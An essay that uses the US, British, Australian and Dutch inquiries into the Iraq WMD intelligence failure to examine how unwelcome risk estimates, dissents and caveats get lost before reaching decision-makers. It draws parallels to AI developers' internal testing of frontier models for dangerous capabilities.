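# What the Iraq war inquiries teach about getting unwelcome AI risk estimates to decision-makers

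## The Iraq inquiries and the estimates they examined

Between 2003 and 2016, the United States, Britain and some of their allies held official inquiries into how their governments came to back the invasion of Iraq on intelligence that proved wrong. Before the war began in March 2003, American and British leaders told the public that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one. Search teams later found no such weapons. Some officials had doubted parts of the case beforehand, and others had warned of what an occupation would bring, but neither group had much effect. The investigators read the secret papers and questioned many of the people who wrote them, so the inquiries left an unusually full record of how institutions misjudge a danger when their leaders have a stake in the answer. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI),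 and the officials who regulate them, now have to judge dangers under similar pressure.

### What leaders claimed and what searchers found

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations (UN) Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. Together these are usually called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). UN inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme and destroyed much of the rest, but they left in December 1998 without accounting for all the chemical and biological material Iraq had made.

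The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the longest of the British investigations, dates President George W. Bush's decision to seek regime change in Iraq to the end of 2001. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wanted to work through the UN. On 24 September 2002 his government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to win over Parliament and the public. Blair wrote in the foreword that he believed the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

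A week later the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), their most authoritative joint assessment, on the same subject. The Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction published its *Report to the President of the United States* in 2005. This report, usually called Silberman-Robb after the commission's two chairmen, lists the NIE's main judgements. The agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, held between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical weapons, had mobile plants for making biological weapons, and owned drones probably meant for delivering them.

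UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November. About two weeks before the war, Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). On 18 March 2003 Blair told the House of Commons it was "palpably absurd" to claim that Saddam had destroyed his weapons on his own initiative. The House voted for war by 412 to 149, and US forces crossed the border two days later.

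The US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence then commissioned the Iraq Survey Group to look for the weapons. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to the CIA. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports its conclusion that Iraq had possessed no chemical or biological weapons before the invasion and had not restarted any of its three programmes. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, who wrote up the group's findings, told the Senate that the nuclear effort had ended in 1991 and that he could not quite exclude some leftover stocks but judged that there were none. PBS (2004) reported from the same hearing that Saddam planned to restart the programmes once the UN lifted its sanctions. The agencies had been right, however, that some of Iraq's missiles could fly farther than 150 kilometres.

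### How an estimate reaches a leader

Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, chaired the second large British investigation. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) opens by describing how raw reports become a judgement. Collectors obtain the material, mostly by intercepting communications, running human agents or taking pictures from above. The agency that collected a report must then validate it. For a human source, it checks whether he could know what he claims to know, whether everyone in the chain has quoted him correctly, and whether he is making things up for money. Analysts who know the subject fit the fragments together. Finally, assessment staff weigh all the sources against one another and judge what they mean for policy.

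Any of these steps can fail without anyone noticing. Butler's committee gives an example from the Second World War, when Britain's main rocket expert looked at the German V-2 on its test stand and ruled that it could not possibly be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, and he was right that one of those could not be that size. But the V-2 burned liquid fuel, and Britain had no expert on liquid-fuel engines.

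In Washington, the last step for the largest questions was the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the procedure. Someone in the executive branch, Congress or the military asks for an estimate. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which manages these joint papers, sets out the questions and oversees a draft, and specialists from each agency argue over the text in one or more meetings. Those who cannot persuade their colleagues may write a dissenting footnote. The draft usually goes to outside experts, and then to a board of agency heads. The finished estimate belonged to the Director of Central Intelligence, who at that time both ran the CIA and spoke for the other agencies, and the agency heads could dissent but could not outvote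 him.

The council's vice chairman told the committee's staff that an NIE typically takes three to six months, but the one on Iraq took 19 days. Four Democratic senators had pressed for it because Congress was about to debate authorising war, and to save time the drafters borrowed language from older papers and skipped the outside panel. The haste was probably not the main cause of what went wrong. The council's guidelines allowed for a fast track of two to three weeks, and the Silberman-Robb commission found that the agencies had made most of the basic errors, and passed them on to policymakers, well before the autumn of 2002. It is also unclear how much the estimate shaped the decision, since, as Kerr points out, Vice President Dick Cheney was stating in public that Iraq had the weapons before the analysts had finished writing.

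The British counterpart is the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which dates from 1936 and sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. Its members include the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the departments that use their work, so producers and users of intelligence agree the text together. A staff of about 30 drafts the papers, specialists debate them, and the committee settles them at a weekly meeting. According to Butler's committee, JIC papers carry no minority reports or noted dissents. If members remain unsure, they may set out alternative readings of the evidence, but all must accept each alternative as viable, and readers are not told who favoured which. A British minister therefore could not have learned from a JIC paper of a split like the one between the State Department's analysts and the CIA's, which an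 American president could see from a footnote.

The president also received intelligence by a quicker route, the CIA's daily brief. The Silberman-Robb commission judged these briefs more alarmist and less nuanced than the NIE, because their repeated headlines made very few sources look like many separate reports. The Senate committee learned that managers often approved papers without reading the raw reports behind them, and that a single analyst's view could reach the president before any equally expert colleague had checked it.

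### The inquiries and what lay outside their reach

After the three investigations in Washington and London reported in 2004 and 2005, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence issued a second round of reports from 2006 to 2008, beginning with *Postwar Findings About Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). Sir John Chilcot, a retired British civil servant, chaired the Iraq Inquiry. Philip Flood, a former Australian diplomat, reviewed Australia's intelligence agencies in 2004, and Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, led a committee on the Netherlands' political support for the war.

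| Inquiry | Date | Remit | Headline finding | Outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, first phase | July 2004 | Quality of US intelligence on Iraq's weapons, terrorist links, regional threat and human rights record | Most major key judgements in the NIE overstated the underlying intelligence or lacked support in it | The president's daily briefs; the accuracy of the weapons judgements |
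| Butler review | July 2004 | British intelligence on weapons programmes, and its accuracy on Iraq | The 2002 dossier left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence | The reasons for going to war; the conduct of US agencies |
| Flood inquiry, Australia | July 2004 | Performance of Australia's intelligence agencies | The evidence on Iraq's weapons was thin, ambiguous and incomplete | The government's decision to join the war |
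| Silberman-Robb commission | March 2005 | Why US agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons, and how to reform them | The agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements | How policymakers used the intelligence |
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, second phase | 2006 to 2008 | Post-war findings, forecasts about post-war Iraq, officials' public statements | Leaders' claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaida lacked support in the intelligence | Leaders' private deliberations |
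| Davids committee, Netherlands | January 2010 | Dutch political support for the invasion | The invasion had no adequate mandate in international law | Decisions in Washington and London |
| Iraq Inquiry (Chilcot) | July 2016 | British decisions on Iraq, 2001 to 2009 | Britain joined the invasion before peaceful options had run out | Whether the war was legal; no right to US papers or witnesses |

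The American inquiries of 2004 and 2005, when the war was still a live political issue, examined the analysts closely but hardly looked at the leaders. The Silberman-Robb commission had no authority to study what policymakers did with the estimates they received. The Senate committee postponed examining whether officials' public statements matched the intelligence, and the White House refused its request for the daily briefs, so it could not fully determine what the president had been told. Some of the committee's members disagreed with its report on a separate question, whether leaders had pressed analysts to change their views.

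The Butler inquiry had similar trouble in Britain. *Statement by Lord Butler* acknowledges the complaint that the inquiry's remit did not cover the reasons for going to war. The inquiry also had under six months, and it finished too soon, because in September 2004, two months after its report came out, the Secret Intelligence Service withdrew a significant part of the intelligence behind the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments.

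Chilcot's inquiry came closest to following the whole path from source to decision. When it opened, Chilcot promised access to all the information the British government held, and to any British witness (*Statement by Sir John Chilcot, Chairman of the Iraq Inquiry*, 2009). Such a broad inquiry took time, and the report appeared seven years later. Chilcot also made clear that the inquiry was not a court, and in his statement on the report's publication, which The Spectator printed, he declined to say whether the war had been legal.

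These bodies agree on many points, most importantly that analysts assumed Iraq had weapons and then interpreted the evidence to fit that assumption. Their agreement should count for somewhat less than several independent findings would. The Arms Control Association noted that the Silberman-Robb commission's review of the evidence largely repeated the Senate committee's. Butler's committee relied on earlier parliamentary work, and one of its five members was Chilcot. Hindsight is also a problem, though the Senate committee at least tried to limit it. Its staff set aside the post-war discoveries, as far as they could, until they had judged the pre-war material on its own terms.

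### Unwelcome estimates

An unwelcome estimate is an assessment that counts against a course of action its recipients favour or have already committed to. An estimate can be unwelcome in this sense without being frightening or correct.

The unwelcome views about Iraq included both reassuring and alarming ones. The view that Iraq had disarmed was reassuring, but it removed the main public argument for the war. Forecasts of disorder and sectarian violence during the occupation also made the war harder to justify. The Senate committee reported in 2007 that American analysts had warned in January 2003 of a long and turbulent struggle to build a stable government in Iraq. Part of the Iraq Inquiry's summary covers Britain's failure to prepare for risks that were already known.

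An institution cannot solve the problem by giving more weight to whoever is most worried. American analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war, and the Silberman-Robb commission found that they were determined never to repeat the mistake. Giving more weight to the most worried analysts would have led them to overestimate Iraq's weapons programmes even more than they did.

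The developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, face a similar problem. A developer's own staff test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Its executives, who want the revenue and can see their rivals gaining, then decide whether to release it, usually under a safety framework that the company wrote for itself. The unwelcome estimate is usually the alarming one, since it can delay a product, though a regulator whose reputation depends on strict rules might be just as reluctant to hear that a model is fairly harmless. The testers are less independent than the CIA's analysts, who did not work for the White House, because they receive their pay, and often shares, from the company whose launch they may delay. Their estimates are also harder to check afterwards. Inspectors could eventually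 search Iraq's factories, but there is nothing to inspect when a model has not yet caused the harm.

An unwelcome estimate can be lost at four stages on its way to a decision-maker, meaning the person or body able to stop or change the action:

1. Nobody forms it. The Iraq Inquiry found that neither the JIC nor the officials who made policy ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons.
2. Somebody forms it, but its caveats and dissents drop away as the text moves up. Kerr describes how the State Department's analysts called the reports that Iraq was seeking African uranium "highly dubious", and how that dissent then disappeared from some later papers.
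3. Doubts about a source stay with the people who have them. CIA officials did not pass on new reasons to distrust an informant with the codename Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN in February 2003, according to the Silberman-Robb commission.
4. The estimate arrives intact, and the decision-maker sets it aside, as happened to the warnings about the occupation.

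## How the possibility of no weapons went unexamined

Iraq's government had told the world for years that it no longer had banned weapons, and by 2003 this was true. Yet before the war no American or British intelligence assessment set out that possibility and weighed the evidence for it. Doubters inside the agencies disputed particular points, such as the purpose of some aluminium tubes, but not whether Iraq had any banned weapons.

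The Iraq Inquiry attributed Britain's failure to consider that Iraq might have no weapons to what it called an ingrained belief. Ministers and intelligence officials shared the belief that Saddam had kept some chemical and biological capability, meant to preserve it and add to it if he could, and was successfully hiding it. They had good grounds for suspicion, since Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to inspectors after the Gulf War. But the belief that Saddam was hiding weapons changed how officials interpreted all later evidence. When inspectors found nothing, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) attributed this to concealment, and when Iraq denied having weapons, the JIC took the denial as further deception. It never considered whether Saddam might have changed course now that he faced an invasion. Even in October 2004, after the Iraq Survey Group had reported, the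 foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament it was "still hard to believe" that any regime could behave so self-destructively.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found the same presumption in Washington, where it affected the collection of intelligence as well as the analysis. Nobody asked the officers who ran human sources to find out whether Iraq had weapons, only how much it was making and where it hid the stocks. Analysts and collectors valued sources who said that the programmes were continuing, and assumed that any who said they had ended were lying or knew nothing. Analysts also argued that Iraq would not buy equipment through front companies if it had an innocent use for it. But colleagues who monitored Iraq's trade under UN sanctions knew that it used front companies for ordinary imports too, partly because the UN's procedure was slow and partly because murkier deals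 made it easier for officials to take a cut.

The agencies had methods for catching this kind of mistake. They could appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, or a red team, which in intelligence means a group that argues an alternative case. The committee found no sign that anyone had used either to question whether the weapons existed. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council thought little was lost by skipping the outside panel, because the experts would only have been "an amen chorus". The NIE's drafters admitted gaps in their knowledge, but they warned that they were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, so a careful reader would have concluded that the truth was likely to be worse.

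### The missed reassessment of early 2003

The return of UN inspectors in November 2002 gave both governments a way to check whether Iraq had banned weapons. The Parliament of Australia's *The Accuracy of the Assessments*, part of a 2004 committee report on Australia's own intelligence, gives the inspectors' findings. On 14 February 2003 Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council that his teams had visited 300 sites without warning and found no banned weapons, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Much old material remained unaccounted for, but Blix cautioned against assuming that it existed. On 7 March he said that his inspectors had investigated the reports of mobile weapons plants and found no evidence of banned activity. By then Iraq was destroying the missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

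The Chilcot inquiry's *Executive Summary* concluded that the JIC should have formally reassessed its judgements after Blix's February report, or at the latest after his report of 7 March. The JIC had last assessed Iraq's capabilities on 9 September 2002. Over the next six months nobody asked it to reassess them, and it did not offer to. In December it made the claims in the government's dossier part of the test for Iraq's declaration, so a truthful declaration was bound to fail.

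American analysts did no better. The NIE had listed a vaccine institute at Amiriyah as a suspected biological weapons plant. When inspectors went there and found no sign of weapons work, analysts concluded that Iraq had deceived inexperienced inspectors. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) suspects a further reason. By that winter, people in both countries' agencies could see that their leaders were committed to overthrowing Saddam, and he thinks they stopped examining the evidence carefully because they knew a new answer would be unacceptable. He offers this as a guess, and the ingrained belief that Iraq had weapons could explain the lack of scrutiny on its own.

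Some simple arithmetic shows how much the belief in deception mattered. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks that if it does, a round of inspections has an even chance of finding some. The inspectors find nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives:

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.82

A second empty round, with the same chance of finding any weapons that existed, would lower the figure to about 69%. But an analyst who assumes that Iraq can hide everything expects searches to come up empty whether or not Iraq has weapons, so he stays at 90% however many empty searches there are.

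The numbers are invented, but the agencies took a position close to the second analyst's. According to Jervis, they treated Iraqi deception as a given rather than a hypothesis to test, and never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide. He quotes a CIA memo whose writer argued that years of fruitless searches for the supposed biological weapons plants "indicate they are well hidden".

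### Layering

A sceptical reader of the NIE would have struggled to see how much of it depended on the assumption that Iraq had active programmes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found several cases of what it called layering, in which analysts based new judgements on earlier ones, with little new evidence, and left out the earlier uncertainty.

The drafters of the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) judged that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons agents and held as much as 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year. They relied largely on an earlier judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. The analysts who made that judgement had relied largely on the presence of a specific tanker truck, which they considered a possible indicator of chemical or biological weapons activity. Readers of the NIE read that the stockpile was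 growing, but could not have known how much that conclusion depended on the truck.

Uncertainty builds up quickly in a chain like this. If a conclusion depends on five inferences, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33% (0.8^5). An analyst who looks only at the last step will feel 80% sure of a conclusion that has about a one-in-three chance of being soundly based.

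The multiplication assumes that the five inferences are independent, so that one being right does not change the odds on the others. Without that assumption, the chance that all five are right could be anything from zero to 80%. (If each 80% already means "80% likely, given that the earlier steps are right", the answer is 33% regardless.) The inferences about Iraq were clearly not independent, because nearly all of them depended on the belief that Iraq had active programmes. If that belief was right, most of them would be right together and 33% would be too low, but if it was wrong, they would fail together and their agreement would give no warning. The 33% is also not the chance that Iraq had chemical weapons, since it might have had them whatever the truck was doing.

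Jervis defends part of the analysts' reasoning. Several weak reports can together make a strong case if each has some chance of being right and they are independent. It was also reasonable to think that a ruler making one kind of banned weapon was probably making others. But the analysts reasoned in a circle when they trusted a report because it fitted what they believed about Iraq, then counted it as further evidence for that belief. For example, the informant Curveball's claims concerned biological weapons, but they seem to have led analysts working on chemical weapons to raise their estimates too.

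### Whether it was groupthink

The Senate committee blamed the presumption on groupthink. Irving Janis, the American psychologist who popularized the term in the 1970s, used it specifically for cases in which the members of a close-knit group want so much to agree that they hold back their doubts and stop appraising the alternatives realistically.

The committee used a looser definition, in which people bring their opinions into line with what they take to be the consensus. It said the agencies had shown four signs of this: they examined few alternatives, gathered information selectively, rationalised collectively, and put pressure on people to conform or withhold criticism. There is good evidence for the first three, much of it from the committee's own work, but the evidence for pressure to conform is much weaker. Analysts from different agencies argued for months over the aluminium tubes,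 and Air Force intelligence put a dissent about Iraq's drones into the NIE itself, neither of which is likely among people keeping quiet for the sake of harmony.

Jervis says that groupthink, taken literally, is the wrong diagnosis. Many of the analysts worked in relative isolation, and the groups they did work in were often large, with changing membership. He grants that the committee was using the word colloquially, for a general pressure towards agreement, and that there is much truth in this. Once everybody believed that Iraq had weapons, nobody had much reason to challenge the belief, and each person drew confidence from the others. But people often agree because they have good reasons to, and Jervis suspects that intelligence successes involve as much agreement as failures do. The inquiries could not test this because they looked only at a failure. He also points out that the intelligence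 services of other countries, including some that opposed the war, believed that Iraq had active programmes, and they were under no pressure to please anyone in Washington.

"Shared assumption" is therefore the better description, and it calls for a different remedy. If people are hiding their doubts, a leader can invite them to speak or ask for their views separately. In 2002, many people would have responded by sincerely saying that Iraq had weapons. A leader needed to assign someone to work out the case that Iraq had none, and the evidence that would support it.

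### Jervis's defence of the conclusion

Jervis does not think that this exercise would have changed the answer. Saddam had built and used such weapons before, had strong reasons to want them again, and still had the money, the technicians and the smuggling network. He was also risking an invasion by obstructing the inspectors, which made little sense if he had nothing to hide. Analysts read each new report against this background, as Jervis thinks they should have. If they had intercepted the same suspicious messages in Canada, he says, they would rightly have drawn different conclusions.

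He does find serious faults in the work. He thinks the analysts should have expressed much less certainty and explained that they had little direct evidence and were relying mostly on Iraq's past behaviour. They should also have considered the possibility that Iraq had no active programmes. But he believes that even with these corrections, they would and should still have judged that Saddam seemed to be pursuing weapons and probably had some. Nobody outside the agencies had worked out the truth either, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world.

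Jervis thinks most readers of the inquiries resist this because of hindsight. They know that the answer was wrong and conclude that the methods must have been bad. Knowing the outcome also makes the right clues look more obvious than they were. If the attackers of 11 September 2001 had used trucks full of chemicals, he says, critics would now be asking why nobody had noticed the Arab students at truck-driving schools.

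Later research has undercut part of Jervis's argument. He thought the truth was too bizarre for anyone to have believed, because he accepted the post-war account that Saddam pretended to have weapons to deter Iran. Samuel Helfont, who teaches strategy at the US Naval War College, reports in War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that scholars have since worked through millions of pages of captured Iraqi records and found no evidence of such a bluff. In the late 1990s Saddam privately told his leadership that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw".

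Helfont describes more ordinary motives for the obstruction. After the Gulf War, Saddam had put his most trusted security service, which also protected him from coups, in charge of hiding weapons from the inspectors. To prove that the hiding had stopped, he would have had to open the service to an inspection programme that American intelligence had penetrated, while Washington wanted him gone. Admitting past lies had not helped him either, because each admission persuaded the inspectors and the Americans that he was hiding more.

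Analysts did not have the Iraqi records in 2002, but they had enough evidence to sketch an alternative. The Parliament of Australia's committee argued that analysts could have made a perfectly plausible case that war, sanctions, bombing and inspections had worked. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, had told interviewers after defecting in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological stocks. Jervis finds it puzzling that the agencies paid so little attention to this. Such a written case might not have persuaded many people in the autumn of 2002, but it would have been available when the inspectors began to report.

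### What lower confidence might have changed

Jervis also doubts that any estimate faithful to the evidence would have changed the decision. This claim is weaker, at least for Britain. The choice in March 2003 was between invading at once and letting the inspectors continue, as most members of the Security Council wanted. A government that is nearly certain a country has weapons expects to learn little from a few more months of inspections, but one that thinks weapons merely probable has good reason to wait. In the example above, an analyst who began at 70% instead of 90% would have fallen to about 37% after the same two empty searches.

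Legal advice had also ruled out regime change as a British aim, so the government had to base its case on disarmament. Robin Cook, the Leader of the House of Commons, was more cautious than his colleagues, although according to the Iraq Inquiry he drew his conclusions from the same information. He told the Commons on 17 March that Iraq probably had some biological toxins and battlefield chemical munitions, but no weapon that it could deliver against a city, and he resigned over the war. Cook was wrong about the munitions, but he was able to oppose the war without guessing that Iraq was disarmed.

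It is harder to say whether lower confidence would have changed the result. More than 130 members of Parliament would have had to change sides to reverse the Commons vote. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reported that Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received correct information. But a less confident estimate would still have fallen well short of correct information. The White House seems the least likely to have been persuaded. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on an international politics blog, quotes an account that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole NIE at the time, and the public campaign for war was under way before the NIE was written.

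### Two Australian agencies with the same reports

Two Australian agencies read much the same material on Iraq and reached different conclusions, which makes their case something close to an experiment. The Office of National Assessments (ONA) was part of the prime minister's department, according to The Strategist's *Iraq lessons learned*. The Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) worked for the military and the defence department. Both received the American and British reporting and knew that their allies disagreed about parts of it.

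The Parliament of Australia's *The Assessments of the Australian Intelligence Community* quotes papers by the Office of National Assessments (ONA) and the Defence Intelligence Organisation (DIO) in date order. In July 2002 the two agencies jointly described Iraq's suspected stocks as small and the nuclear evidence as patchy. On 12 September ONA still saw "no firm evidence" of new chemical or biological weapons production. A day later, in an unclassified paper that ministers later used in Parliament, it called Iraq "highly likely" to have such weapons. DIO did not make the same shift, and on 31 December it reported no known production of chemical weapons, and no known production or testing of biological weapons since 1991.

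A month later ONA learned that an Iraqi artillery unit had orders to make sure inspectors found no chemical residue on its equipment. ONA concluded that Saddam "must have WMD" and was hiding them so well that inspectors could not find them all even if they had years. There is an innocent reason for such orders in Iraqi records that have since become available. Helfont writes that officials feared traces of a long-defunct programme would set off a false alarm.

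DIO told the Parliament of Australia's committee that the two agencies had differed over whether to "infer the worst and assume the worst", and that it had tried not to go beyond the evidence. The committee judged that the most sceptical assessments had proved the most accurate, and that after September 2002 these were largely DIO's. However, the committee had seen only extracts from 14 of DIO's 189 or more reports and from 26 of ONA's. Hindsight also favours DIO, since ONA would look shrewder if searchers had found a stockpile. Even then, the order to the artillery unit would not have been enough evidence for ONA's "must".

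So a second assessor can hold confidence down even without evidence of its own. But DIO did not raise the possibility that Iraq had no weapons. It still thought Iraq had probably kept some from before the Gulf War, and the extracts the committee saw contain hardly anything about what the inspectors had failed to find. DIO shared its sources with ONA and knew the same history of Iraqi lies. To get that possibility examined, a government would have to ask the second assessor to explain the evidence as if the main view were false.

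It would also have to notice when its two assessors disagree. Months after the invasion, ONA and DIO both told the committee that their views had not differed much.

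## How recorded dissent and caveats lost force on the way up

Readers of the NIE had a better chance than Australia's ministers of noticing that their advisers disagreed, because three agencies had written dissents into it. The longest dispute was about aluminium tubes, which the CIA considered the key evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The dissenters were right about the tubes, and Energy Department specialists had set out the main reasons by August 2001. But each time people shortened or retold the argument, they left out more of the dissenters' case.

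### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy, each 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes for any purpose, because they could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the heavier atoms collect at the wall, away from the lighter ones that a bomb needs.

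The CIA told policymakers that April that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, CIA analysts argued that the alloy and the fine manufacturing tolerances far exceeded what a rocket needs, and that Iraq was paying a high price and buying through intermediaries. They also believed the dimensions matched a 1950s centrifuge designed by the German scientist Gernot Zippe. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, increased their confidence by advising that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

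The Energy Department, which employed the government's main nuclear specialists, published its doubts one day after the CIA's first paper. A month later it found that the tubes were a better match for an 81 mm rocket Iraq already made from similar tubes. Inspectors had found more than 66,000 of those similar tubes at an Iraqi factory in 1996. In August the department added an eight-page technical analysis. The tubes were about half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested before the Gulf War, and their walls were more than three times as thick as those of known aluminium rotors. To use them, Iraq would have had to restart its centrifuge development from the beginning. The specialists called centrifuge use "credible but unlikely".

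The number of tubes was odd too. The Silberman-Robb commission reports that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make one bomb a year. Iraq was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run.

Most of the CIA's arguments did not hold up when checked. The Senate committee found that Zippe's rotors had walls less than 1 mm thick and were less than half as long as Iraq's tubes. The NIE cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27. Iraq also had to hide its purchases whatever the tubes were for, since it could not legally import any military goods.

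The tolerances were harder to explain. Rocket engineers at the Defense Department told the committee that they were tighter than a rocket needed, but that an inexperienced designer might well ask for them. After the war the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets, although it found that Iraq had been accepting cruder tubes for the same rocket. The CIA therefore had some reason for its suspicion, but it was wrong to treat the rocket explanation as very unlikely. It had relied for that judgment on Army analysts who did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket.

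### A majority without a shared reason

The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted the Energy specialists' judgement and drew a larger conclusion from it. In its alternative view, included in the declassified *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), the bureau granted that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the means of building them. But it wrote that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that he had a comprehensive programme, and it refused to predict when a programme it could not see would produce a bomb. It considered the tubes far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq made so little effort to hide the purchases.

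The Energy Department dissented only in part. *Iraq* (2002), a technical note from its Office of Intelligence, repeats the judgement that the aluminium tubes were probably for conventional weapons, but adds that other signs showed an intention to revive the nuclear programme. These included attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, and the reports about African uranium. The Silberman-Robb commission thought this evidence far too weak. The Energy analyst who attended the NIE's drafting meeting denied any political pressure, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

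Four of the agencies behind the NIE's nuclear section analysed intelligence from every kind of source. The two inquiries' accounts of their positions can be put side by side:

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without them? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | No | Yes |
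| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department bureau | No | No | No |

Three of the four agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. But only two accepted the tubes as evidence, and only one thought the case held up without them, so neither reason had majority support. Someone who read that "most agencies" believed in the programme would naturally have assumed that their reasons were compatible.

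### From the annex to the president

The CIA's reading of the tubes had circulated for about a year and a half before the dissenters could write anything into an NIE. The CIA told the Senate committee that its first assessment of the tubes was an item in the president's daily brief. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA produced at least nine more papers on them. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not see them or object. The State Department's bureau published nothing of its own on the tubes until after the NIE. On 8 September 2002, before work on the estimate had begun, Condoleezza Rice told CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs".

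It is unclear how much the leaders knew of the dispute. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, said he first heard of it in mid-September 2002, and the Senate committee concluded that he could have given the president only the CIA's view before then. But the Silberman-Robb commission cites a November 2001 CIA memorandum to senior officials that mentioned "divergent views" about the tubes. Both accounts may be right, since a passing mention in a memorandum is easy to miss.

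The dissenters had plenty of room in the NIE but did not control its main text. The NIE's managers took the majority's passage on the tubes from a CIA paper published that September, while the Energy Department and the State Department's bureau added long text boxes and contributed to an annex. An interagency committee of nuclear specialists could have gone through the technical arguments, but it tried several times to meet in the preceding weeks and failed each time.

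The finished document was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, so it mattered where a dissent appeared. The drafters wrote on page 24 that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore". The State Department bureau's doubts about this appeared on page 84, in an annex about aluminium tubes, where a reader checking the uranium claim would be unlikely to look.

One of the bureau's analysts told the Senate committee that many officials read only the key judgements at the front. The bureau kept two full paragraphs there, including the rocket explanation, but they came at the very end. The Energy Department's dissent was cut to one bracketed sentence, which began by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and gave no reason for doubting that the tubes were for centrifuges. The main text attributed the centrifuge reading to "most agencies". The four agencies that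 weighed all the evidence were evenly split, and the drafters got a majority only by counting two others that collect intercepts and satellite pictures but do not do such analysis.

The key judgements also omitted some caveats. The drafters wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", and two CIA analysts later said that "we judge" or "we assess" should have preceded the claim. Another CIA analyst regretted the unqualified sentence about uranium and blamed the rush. With more time, the analysts might have restored the caveats.

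The dissent did reach the White House. A separate summary of the NIE for the president included the State Department bureau's view that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort", so the CIA did not hide the disagreement from him. But he got that summary once and the daily brief six mornings a week.

The Silberman-Robb commission blamed the alarmist tone of the daily briefs partly on their format, since headlines had no room for doubt. When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer usually went out as another item, so one official's question could make a subject look more important to every other reader. Some items also dismissed contrary evidence as an Iraqi "cover story" without saying why. After the NIE, the CIA continued to tell senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but it also gave them a reason to ignore the dissent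 by adding that the rocket explanation was probably a cover story.

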